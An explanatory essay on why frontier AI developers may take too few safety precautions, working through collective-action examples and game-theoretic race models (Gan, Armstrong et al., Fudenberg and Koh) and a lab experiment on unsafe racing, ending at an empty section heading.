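# Mandatory and voluntary precautions against AI risk

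## Why might companies take too few precautions on their own?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Their models can cause harm by accident, through misuse, or by pursuing unintended goals. A precaution is anything a developer does, at some disadvantage to itself, to make such harm less likely or less severe. It may test a model for dangerous abilities before release, protect it from theft, train it to refuse certain requests, or wait. Developers take some precautions because they want to. They have publicly promised to take others (voluntary commitments), and the law requires others, with penalties for companies that fail to comply (mandates).

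How much the law should require depends partly on what companies would do without it. Economic theory gives several reasons to expect that they would do too little, starting with the cost of precautions. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list several expenses: collecting better data, testing the system, and studying its likely effects on society. Precautions may also make a product perform worse, as a speed cap does for a self-driving car, and they keep some profitable products from being built. Above all, precautions take time. If the first company to reach the market wins most of it, a delay of a few months can cost more than all the testing. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may not bring such an advantage, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from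 its mistakes. They present their analysis as the pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

Safety research also uses computing power that a developer could use to serve customers or train stronger models. As Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, chips busy with one of these jobs are not available for the others.

### Customers, courts and regulators

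Drug companies also gain from getting to market early, yet they do not generally race each other to sell untested drugs. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that drug companies bear the consequences of their own safety failures. Customers who know that a product is dangerous pay less for it or buy something else, and the maker's reputation suffers. People injured by the product can sue under liability law. Regulators set a minimum standard and fine companies that fall below it. AI companies face all three incentives too, but Askell and colleagues argue that each is weaker for them.

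Customers cannot reward a company for safety they are unable to judge. An airline passenger cannot inspect the flight software, and a chatbot user is in much the same position. Waiting to learn from a model's failures is a poor plan when a failure might be irreversible. Even the developer may not know how risky its model is, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input.

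Still, customers give AI companies some incentive to invest in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot could give a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because the fees it can negotiate do not capture all the value that its safety work creates. The analysis covers everyday errors like the chatbot's and leaves out the catastrophes that worry people most, so it supports the customer incentive only where the harm is modest and falls on the business that bought access to the AI.

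Liability is less effective when harm is spread across many people. If AI-written text slowly wears down people's trust in what they read online, no court can easily say which company owes what to whom. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Liability also cannot fully deter very large harms. A company worth $100 billion that risks doing $1 trillion of damage can lose only $100 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to avoid the other $900 billion of damage. Liability also does little to protect people not yet born, because they cannot sue.

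Hardly any regulation was aimed at AI in 2019. Askell and colleagues expected such regulation to be hard to write, because regulators would need a detailed grasp of the technology and because AI companies can move abroad fairly easily. Governments have passed AI laws since then, so this part of their argument is more dated than the rest.

The argument so far assumes that companies care only about profit, which Askell and colleagues use as a worst case. They do not believe this is true of real companies, which consist of people, many of whom would rather not hurt anyone. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

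### Three companies and one precaution

A small example shows how sensible companies can end up taking too few precautions. Suppose three companies can each pay 5 for a precaution, such as a round of testing that makes a serious accident less likely. Each precaution saves every company 3 and the public another 3.

One company's testing can also protect its rivals, because an accident at one developer could turn the public against all of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares this to Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant whose partial meltdown in 1979 damaged the whole industry's reputation.

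One precaution, then, costs 5 and produces 12 in benefits: 3 for each company and 3 for the public. The company that pays gets only 3 of the 12. The other 9 is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one deciding. Since 3 is less than 5, the company declines. What its rivals do makes no difference to this choice, as its net gain in each case shows:

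| Rivals that pay | Company pays | Company does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 6 |

In every row, the company is better off by 2 if it keeps its money. A company that does so while its rivals pay is free riding, which means it benefits from their precautions without paying for its own. Juvshik's *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* compares this to a city subway that everyone wants but each resident would prefer the others to fund. All three companies face the same payoffs, so none of them pays and each ends up with 0, although each would have netted 4 if all three had paid. This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all acted but each does better by not acting. Trust does not solve it here, because even a company that is certain both rivals will pay gains 2 by not paying.

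Suppose now that the precaution costs 10 instead of 5. If all three companies pay, each gets 9 back and loses 1, so they would turn the precaution down even if they could sign a binding agreement. Yet each precaution is still worth 12 to the companies and the public combined. An agreement among companies can therefore end the free riding and still fail to account for benefits to the public. Gan makes the same distinction. The common rule in that model serves the developers' joint interest, which differs from society's because it leaves out losses to everyone else.

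The example understates what a company can lose by taking precautions. The company loses only 5 in the example, but in a race it may also fall behind its rivals. When one developer cuts safety work to go faster, it improves its own chances of winning and reduces its rivals' chances, which gives them a reason to cut too. Askell and colleagues, following earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and others, call this a race to the bottom. In Gan's model, each developer bears only its own share of the danger that its speed adds (a third if there are three developers) but keeps the whole benefit of better odds in the race.

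Industry leaders have described their position in similar terms. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026). One would expect such statements from people caught in a collective action problem, but they are fairly weak evidence because an executive who doubts that any agreement will be reached loses little by endorsing one.

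### What "inefficient" can mean

People who call individual precautions inefficient may mean different things. The simplest complaint is that companies do too little, as in the example, where nobody pays 5 for something worth 12. Some evidence from outside the models supports this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, the developer or the business using the model had not taken a known precaution.

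Another concern is that a precaution improves safety less than it should when rivals don't take it too. Suppose a developer holds back a model for three months of extra tests, and a competitor releases a similar one in the meantime. The public faces about the same danger, and the careful company has lost customers. That company may have taken exactly the right amount of precaution, but part of its effort is still wasted. Gan finds that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all developers.

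Companies can also duplicate or contradict each other's work. If three companies each design a test for the same danger, they pay for the same work three times. If they then report the results on different scales, customers cannot tell which model is safest, which weakens the incentive they are supposed to provide for companies to be safe.

These complaints call for different remedies. A shared testing standard could end most of the duplication without penalties, since a company that adopts it saves money. It would not stop a rival from using the three months to get ahead. A company that simply does too little may need only a stronger reason to act, which either a court or a regulator could provide.

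### How separate efforts combine

How much good a precaution does often depends on how many others there are, although the example also assumed that precautions simply add up. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* considers systems that many people look after, and separates cases in which reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the smallest effort, or on the largest. Economists call the last two "weakest link" and "best shot". *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction to AI.

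The danger from training ever stronger models is roughly additive, at least in Gan's account. Each developer that pushes ahead adds some risk of a catastrophe that would hit everyone, and each one that slows down reduces that risk a little, whatever the others do. The numbers in the table therefore apply, and companies are tempted to free ride on each other's caution.

Safeguards against misuse are closer to a weakest link. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model that will give it, and strict refusals at two companies achieve little if the third is lax. Suppose that the three precautions together save each company 9, as before, but that they save nothing unless all three companies pay. A company that pays now nets 4 if both rivals pay and loses 5 if either does not, while a company that keeps its money gets 0 in both cases. Let *p* be the chance it gives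 to both rivals paying. Paying is worthwhile when

4*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 0,

which means when *p* is above 5/9, or about 56%.

Here a single holdout destroys the whole benefit, so whether companies take precautions depends on trust, which made no difference in the additive case. If each company is fairly confident that the others will take precautions, all of them do and none has a reason to stop, but if confidence drops below the threshold, they all stop. A believable promise might therefore be enough among three companies that know each other well. With more companies, a holdout becomes more likely, so the case for requiring precautions from all of them is strong here.

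Published safety research is the standard example of a best shot. Once one team publishes a better way to make models robust against attack, or to prove that software behaves as intended, every developer can use it. Suppose the research costs 5, the first discovery saves each of three companies 3 and the public 3, and repeating it adds nothing. No company will pay for the research alone, so the market still fails. But if a law made all three companies do the research, they would spend 15 to get 12, which is worse than doing nothing. It would be better for one company to do the work and the others to share the cost, or for a government to fund it. If one company is so large that the discovery would save it 6, it will pay for the research itself and let the others benefit, so no help is needed.

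Blomquist and colleagues note that a better understanding of what goes on inside a model can also make it easier to build more powerful ones. A developer may then keep even the best finding to itself, so nobody else benefits from it.

### From private choice to law

In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville and Baum (2021) review the usual solutions to collective action problems (government regulation, private markets and groups that organise themselves) and doubt that any one of them can deal with every problem AI raises. In practice, arrangements range from complete freedom to compulsion. Under private choice, each company decides what to test and when to release, and answers only to its customers and the courts. A company can go further and publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. In a joint pledge, several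 companies make the same promises together. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI did this at the White House on 29 September 2026, in a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Gan notes that the accord carries no penalties. Under co-regulation, the government sets the aim or the backstop, and industry or private bodies fill in the details or check them. A mandate makes the precaution a legal duty for every company the law covers, whether or not its rivals would have done the same.

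## How much does one company's restraint achieve compared with a rule for all?

In the example of three companies and one precaution, no company could pull ahead of the others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race. This short paper, which a journal published in 2016, is the starting point for many later models of competition over AI. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

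Suppose that no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, and that each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety level *s* by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth *s*, the chance that the team's AI avoids disaster, so the team gains *s*ε/μ. But it would have won anyway 1/*n* of the time, and in those cases the chance of disaster is now higher by ε, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/*n*. If μ is 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams each choose 1/5, which raises it to 80%.

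Knowing more about rivals can make the race even more dangerous. When every team's skill is public, the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows. If it took more, the runner-up could win by taking none. With two teams, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

Gan works out what happens if one team holds back while the rest race, which Armstrong and colleagues do not, and compares the result with the effect of a rule that binds everyone.

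### What each company chooses

Gan models three companies through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company has its own chips, and its computing power doubles every six months. It divides this power among serving customers, capability research (training stronger models) and safety research. In the main version of the model, safety research gets 5%. The company chooses a fixed share for capability research for the whole period, and the rest goes to serving customers.

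If the companies put 50% into capability research, the period lasts 18 months. Cutting that to 25% lengthens it only to about 22 months. One reason is that research has diminishing returns, so four times the computing power only doubles the pace. A slower company also reaches each later stage with more chips than it would have had otherwise.

Gan considers the danger of a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI. The hazard is the monthly rate at which this happens if it has not happened already. Part of the hazard comes from having a capable model in use and accumulates each month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet and accumulates with each gain in capability. If the cumulative hazard over the whole period is *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and a probability of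 about 11%. Gan sets *H* at 1.39 for development at full speed, which gives a probability of 75%.

Safety research reduces both parts of the hazard, and what companies learn also makes later models safer. A year of this research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down gives safety knowledge time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also means spending more months with models that are already dangerous. Gan combines the two effects in the "value of a month", *V*, the amount by which cumulative hazard falls when slowing down delays the end of the period by a month. In the main version, *V* is large when companies race and shrinks as they slow down, so the early months of delay reduce the hazard most.

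### When is another month of delay worth it?

A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a business worth *B*, and the winner of the race also gets a prize worth 3*B*. Arriving first helps a company win the prize but does not guarantee it, since customers may later switch to a better model. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies the company's odds against that rival by e^κ, where κ is 0.075. A company that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

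Consider first a common rule that sets the same research share for all three companies and aims to maximise their combined payoff. An extra month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard by *V*. It also postpones everyone's earnings by a month, which costs the discount rate *r*, or 0.25%. Nobody's chance of winning changes, because all three are equally late. The rule should therefore keep adding delay until

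*V* = *r*.

A company benefits less from a month's delay if it delays alone. It causes only a third of the industry's hazard, so total hazard falls by *V*/3. It still loses 0.25% by postponing its earnings, and it also falls behind its competitors. Its chance of winning drops by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points, which is a loss of 0.05*B* on a prize of 3*B*. This is 2.5% of the company's expected value of 2*B* (its business plus a one-third chance of the prize). To justify the delay, the benefit to the company must therefore be at least 0.25% + 2.5% = 2.75% of its value. Since the company counts only a third of *V*, *V* must be at least three times that.

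For any number of companies *N*, with π standing for the prize's share of the industry's total value (here one half), the condition is

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

With Gan's numbers, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Of this, 0.25% is ordinary impatience, which also counts under the common rule. Another 0.50% arises because each company ignores the danger it creates for the other two. The remaining 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize. A racing company therefore rejects any month of delay that cuts hazard by less than 8.3%, although the three companies together would gain from any month that cut it by more than 0.25%.

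### One company, or all three

The gap between those two thresholds leads to very different outcomes:

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company holds back | 0.06% at that company, 35% at its rivals | 69 months at that company, about 20 at its rivals | 57% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
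| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One company's restraint lowers the probability by 18 percentage points, about 27% of the reduction from a rule imposing the same restraint on every company. Gan finds a similar ratio for milder limits. The risk falls to 68% if one company cuts its capability research to 10%, and to 52% if a rule holds all three companies to 10%.

The 27% figure depends partly on how risk is measured. It compares reductions in the probability of a catastrophe. If cumulative hazard is compared instead, one company's restraint achieves about 40% of what the common rule does. The figure for probability is lower because two companies are still racing, and a catastrophe that the careful company avoids is likely to happen at one of them. If AI development were less dangerous overall, the two percentages would be closer.

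Applying Gan's payoff formula to these figures shows the careful company's chance of winning the prize falling from a third to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though a catastrophe is less likely, while its two rivals' expected payoffs more than double. Under the common rule, each of the three would get more than three times what it gets from racing. However, a joint promise to slow down would not hold in this model, because each company could gain by speeding up once the others had slowed.

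Rivals slow down a little in Gan's main case because each already has nearly an even chance of winning, so extra speed is worth less to them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, expect more from individual restraint. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, their model implies that if one company credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every company better off. In Gan's model, the response to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three companies, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times each company's business and speed up if it is worth less. In the main case it is worth exactly three times as much, which gives little reason to count on rivals slowing down too.

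The 6% figure depends on a research share of 0.06%, which means almost no capability research and a takeoff period of nearly six years. If a government could sustain only a year's delay, even the best common rule would leave the risk at 47%.

### More safety research without a speed limit

A law could leave companies free to race but require them to do more safety research. Gan tests this by raising every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, slightly lower than when one company stops almost all its capability research. Adding a common limit on capability research lowers the risk to 4%.

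Better safety research makes each month of delay less valuable, so the companies raise capability research from 50% to 75%, which cancels part of the benefit. The same thing happens if safety research becomes 25% more productive. The risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept their speed, but they speed up and it falls only to 66%.

The companies in this test spend 25% on safety and 75% on capability research, which leaves nothing for customers. They can do this because Gan leaves customer revenue out of their payoffs. Real companies need that revenue to pay for their chips, so they would probably offset less of a safety requirement than the modeled companies do.

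Gan applies the result to the September 2026 accord, which sets no limit on speed. Each company still gains as much from being early, so in the model they all race as fast as before. The accord's audits can reduce risk only if they lead to more or better safety research. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but would still leave each company free to choose its speed.

This finding is narrower than it may sound, because Gan does not measure how well audits work, and in the model a failed audit cannot delay a release. If board committees did hold back models that failed their audits, the accord would slow development after all.

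*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, proposes one form a common rule on speed could take. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Independent auditors with extensive access to the companies would check compliance. The AI Futures Project recognises that any fixed share would cause most of the delay early, while models are still relatively weak, even though slowing down matters more towards the end. It would eventually prefer a limit on the risk each company may run, as estimated by outside assessors, but thinks this would take longer to prepare and be harder to do well.

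### If every company published its findings

Gan finds one other way to slow companies to the pace of the common rule, and it needs no limit on research. If all three companies publish their capability findings immediately, they work from the same knowledge. A company that does more research then advances its rivals as much as itself, so its chance of winning stays at one third.

Publication also changes how much danger a company takes into account. If one company's extra research brings everyone's arrival forward by a third of a month, it adds a third of *V* to the industry's hazard. The company bears all of that added hazard and gains a third of *r* from arriving earlier. Setting the two equal gives *V* = *r*, the same condition as under the common rule. Free riding usually leaves safety research underfunded, but here it holds back capability research, because no company wants to pay for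 discoveries that its competitors get for free.

The AI Futures Project applies similar reasoning to enforcing its safety requirement. Companies might relabel capability research as safety research, and a regulator would find the two hard to tell apart. But if companies had to publish the results, one that cheated would be paying for research that also helps its competitors.

Real companies would not publish everything immediately. Gan notes that a delay gives the publisher a head start, that keeping research private brings back part of the race, and that foreign rivals can read whatever is published. Gan considers the danger of misaligned AI but not of misuse, which publication could make easier.

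Publishing findings might also make the race more dangerous if companies with the same knowledge could still get ahead by skipping tests. In the public-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' older race model, the leader takes only as much precaution as its lead allows, so teams with exactly equal skill would take none. Gan avoids this outcome by holding safety research fixed and assuming that everyone arrives at the same time.

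### The number of companies

A single company would have no race to win and no rival's losses to ignore. With *N* = 1, Gan's condition for a racing company becomes *V* = *r*, the same as for the common rule. Each additional company makes the race harder:

| Companies | Required value of a month | Computing power for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
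| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

Under the table's assumptions, a new company adds no danger of its own if everyone's research share stays the same. It divides the existing hazard into smaller parts, so each company ignores more of it. If each newcomer instead brings its own hazard, each company may respond by slowing down, but the total risk still rises with every added company in the cases Gan calculates, which run from one company to five.

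Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In their model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. The industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each company splits its share between speed and safety. When more companies share the pool, less of it goes into safety.

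They also find that above a critical number of companies, the race continues even though each company expects building AGI to do it more harm than good. A company that withdrew would still suffer from any catastrophe its rivals caused, so it may as well stay and try to win. Executives who warn about AI while spending billions on it, and who ask for rules that bind everyone, could therefore be acting consistently.

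The effect of limiting chips or other resources depends on the same critical number of companies. More resources per company always speed up development, but below that number they can also make it safer, because companies can spend on both speed and safety. Restricting resources in an industry with few companies could therefore make development less safe. According to UChicago Harris, the work supports reducing the number of competitors while giving more support to those that remain, and a cautious public project might also help.

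More competition does not raise the risk in every model. Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies may even wait too long to release, because each hopes to learn from its rivals' experiments, and that a rush to release is more likely when companies use similar technology. Tsoy's competing travel agencies spend more on safety, but they compete for ordinary customers rather than for a single large prize.

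The case for fewer companies is therefore strongest where being first matters most. Even there, a merger would not make a company take the public's losses into account, and it would concentrate control of the technology.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

Gan's 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The project's writers say they are highly uncertain and give the number "for the sake of example". The 18 months and the three companies come from the same example.

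Gan therefore repeats the calculation with a 25% risk at full speed. A common rule then lowers the risk to about 4%, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Racing companies need each month of delay to reduce hazard by 1.7%, about seven times the threshold under a common rule, compared with 33 times before. The direction of the result is the same, but the benefit is much smaller.

Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Gan reasonably argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such general estimates. But below about 12%, the model no longer fits its own starting point, because impatience and disregard for rivals' losses would push companies to spend more than 50% on capability research even without the contest.

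The benefit of waiting also depends on how much companies learn from it. In the worked example, Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. If safety research taught companies nothing, delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow them down. Someone who doubts that safety research makes much progress before more capable models exist therefore has good reason to doubt the 6%.

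The model's explanation of why companies race is less certain than its finding that they do. Removing the contest for the prize first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, so the contest seems to explain over 90% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If companies first count all the danger they create for each other, the risk drops to 33%, and the contest explains only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, so a company that ignores two thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to the prize. Averaging the two orders attributes 65% of the gap to the contest, or 44% in the case with the lower risk. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that companies in the model would choose a research share of 50%, rather than measuring it from real companies' behaviour.

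Still, a smaller prize would help in either case. If the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, the risk falls from 75% to 49%. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study one way to shrink the prize, which is for companies to agree in advance to give a large part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. A company then misses out on less profit if it loses the race, so it has less reason to cut safety. In their model, companies often gain from joining such an agreement, provided they all join and trust the winner to pay.

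The common rule also serves only the companies, so it may not be the best rule for society. The best rule would require more delay if it counted the public's losses in a catastrophe, and less if it counted the benefits people would miss while waiting for better AI. Gan also leaves out foreign developers. A country that slowed its own companies while others raced on would be in a similar position to the single careful company.

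Finally, the companies in this model choose a research share once and keep it. At full speed, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, so it would be better to move quickly at first and slow down near the end. The companies also cannot watch each other and respond, which is partly why a joint promise fails. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that can change speed at any time, so each can hold back for as long as the other does.

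## Can rival companies hold back without a law?

A joint promise fails in Gan's model because each company chooses its speed once and cannot react to what the others do. Real developers choose again with every AI model they train, so a company that expects to face the same rivals next year has something to lose by taking advantage of them today.

The three companies from the earlier example show the effect. Each nets 4 if all three pay for the precaution and 0 if none does, and a company that keeps its money while the other two pay nets 6. Suppose that they choose every quarter instead of only once, and that each pays for as long as the others do but stops for good once anyone stops. Let δ be the weight a company puts on next quarter's payoff compared with this quarter's. A company that goes on paying gets 4 each quarter, which adds up to 4/(1 − δ). A company that stops gets 6 once and then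 nothing. Paying is better when

4/(1 − δ) > 6,

which means when δ is above 1/3. Most companies care far more than that about the next quarter, so the precaution could survive without a court or a regulator.

This works only if the other companies notice when one stops taking the precaution. If they take *k* quarters to notice, that company collects 6 in each of those quarters, and the condition becomes δ^*k* > 1/3. With δ at 0.9, the condition holds for a delay of ten quarters but not eleven.

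For voluntary precautions to last, the rivalry must also have no known end. In a quarter that everyone knows to be the last, no company fears a later response from its rivals, so none takes precautions. Companies then have no reason to take precautions in the quarter before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter. A race for one decisive prize has a similar problem, because a company about to win it doesn't need to worry about what its rivals do next.

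### Two companies that watch each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two AI companies can sustain restraint. At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can see the other's progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as neither company's capability is above the threshold. Once the leader passes it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A pause does not remove this risk immediately, because existing models stay dangerous until the threshold catches up.

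Each unit of a company's own capability raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit by a smaller amount, β. If both companies race, each one's profit therefore grows at a rate of α − β. Both discount future profit at a rate *r*.

Suppose the two are level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed *g* alongside safety. Their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but they face no hazard. If both race, their profits grow at α − β and they face a hazard λ, which is constant in the simplest case. For every unit of profit at the start, the total value of each course to a company is

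pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

racing: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the companies give up by pacing. If the hazard rises as the companies move further ahead of safety, λ is the effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same as it is under the rising hazard.

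Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = ½ and an effective hazard of 0.9. Pacing gives up growth of 0.5, less than the hazard of 0.9, so the companies should prefer it. Pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.400, and racing is worth 1/2.9, or 0.345. The numbers illustrate the algebra and do not describe the real industry.

### Preferring restraint and sticking to it

Two companies can both prefer pacing and still end up racing. What lasts is an equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither company can gain by changing its own plan alone. The paper derives two cutoffs for this:

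| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The lower cutoff applies to a different question from the payoff comparison, but it is the same number because the companies can see each other. If one company stops pacing, its rival speeds up at once, so the first company gains no lead and both end up racing. The tempting payoff of 6 in the three-company example has no counterpart here. Fudenberg and Koh also let the companies threaten to race forever after any breach, but below the lower cutoff even that threat cannot sustain permanent pacing.

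The upper cutoff has no counterpart in the payoff comparison. It is higher because a leader that slows down alone loses the full α on its missing capability. When both companies hold back, each loses α but regains β because its rival is also less capable.

The example, with a hazard of 0.9, falls between the cutoffs. Suppose one company is level with safety and slightly ahead of its rival (by 0.1 units). It could slow to the speed of safety and let the rival catch up. If the rival then races on, the leader ends up with 0.340, less than the 0.345 it would get by racing from the start. If the rival joins it in pacing, the leader gets 0.370. The leader should slow down only if it thinks the rival will join in. Even without penalties, public statements could matter in this middle range because they may change what each company expects of the other. The support that company leaders voiced for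 pacing in September 2026 might have had some such effect in this range, but could not have had it below the lower cutoff.

Faster safety research helps restraint last because companies then give up less growth by pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cutoff to 0.8, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows slowly enough with distance from the threshold, racing remains possible however fast safety advances.

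Private restraint is easier to sustain in this model than in Gan's, partly because companies can respond to each other and partly because no company ever wins the race for good. Profits continue indefinitely, so a company that cheats always has future profits to lose. The threat of a response would deter cheating much less if a small lead could become permanent control of the market. The result also depends on where the companies start. If they are already far ahead of safety, waiting for it to catch up costs too much, and even companies that follow the pacing plan end up racing.

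A larger problem is that the companies count only their own lost profits. Suppose that racing would make both companies' profits grow by 8% a year and that safety advances at half of full speed. Pacing costs them 4% a year in growth, so they prefer to race unless the chance of disaster is above 4% a year. A chance just below that adds up to about one in three over ten years, which the public would presumably not accept. Companies that hold back only when it is profitable can therefore start much too late for everyone else.

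### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies often use models internally before they release them, so rivals see progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model by assuming that a company's new capability becomes public, and starts to earn money and create danger, only after a fixed time. A company that secretly speeds up can then build a lead while its rival is still holding back, and it keeps that lead after the rival finds out and starts to race.

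With the example's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400, and cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival detects it immediately. The value of cheating rises towards 0.417 as the delay in detection grows. Restraint fails once the delay exceeds about 0.6 of a period, because cheating is then worth more than pacing. A period is the time in which a company at full speed would multiply its profit by about seven if its rival stood still. The delay matters only at intermediate levels of danger, because pacing holds at any delay if the effective hazard is very high and fails even with immediate detection if it is low.

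Companies could therefore gain by committing to reveal what they have built. The paper suggests an evaluator who works inside the company but comes from an outside organisation such as METR, a research group that tests AI models. This would be a precaution in itself and would make other precautions easier to keep up.

### How people play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants recruited online and asked each to run a company in a simplified technology race. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The immediate payoff was also higher for unsafe development: 2.4 units rather than 1 against a safe rival, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one.

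Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so players didn't know which would be the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

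With an average of nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose unsafe development could expect about 61 units each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Mutual restraint was clearly the better outcome in the two riskier groups. Yet among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the share of unsafe choices was still 56% in each of those groups, compared with 64% in the 10% group.

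The researchers' two main predictions, registered before they collected data, were that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. A 10% group, added later, chose unsafe development more often than the others, so people did respond to risk, though not by much.

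In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a player would do the same more than doubled. Players who opened with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe moves later.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, players who had fallen behind made more unsafe choices, but this result is statistically significant only if the analysis also accounts for each player's first move, and then barely (*p* = 0.048). Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those who were ahead took, if anything, more risks. Each move also depends on everything that came before it in the race, so none of these patterns proves that one move caused the next.

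Still, the threat that rivals will match their behavior is what restrains companies in a repeated game. People in the experiment did tend to match each other, but matching can spread recklessness as easily as caution, and more than half of all choices were unsafe even where caution had a much higher payoff.

### Language models as players

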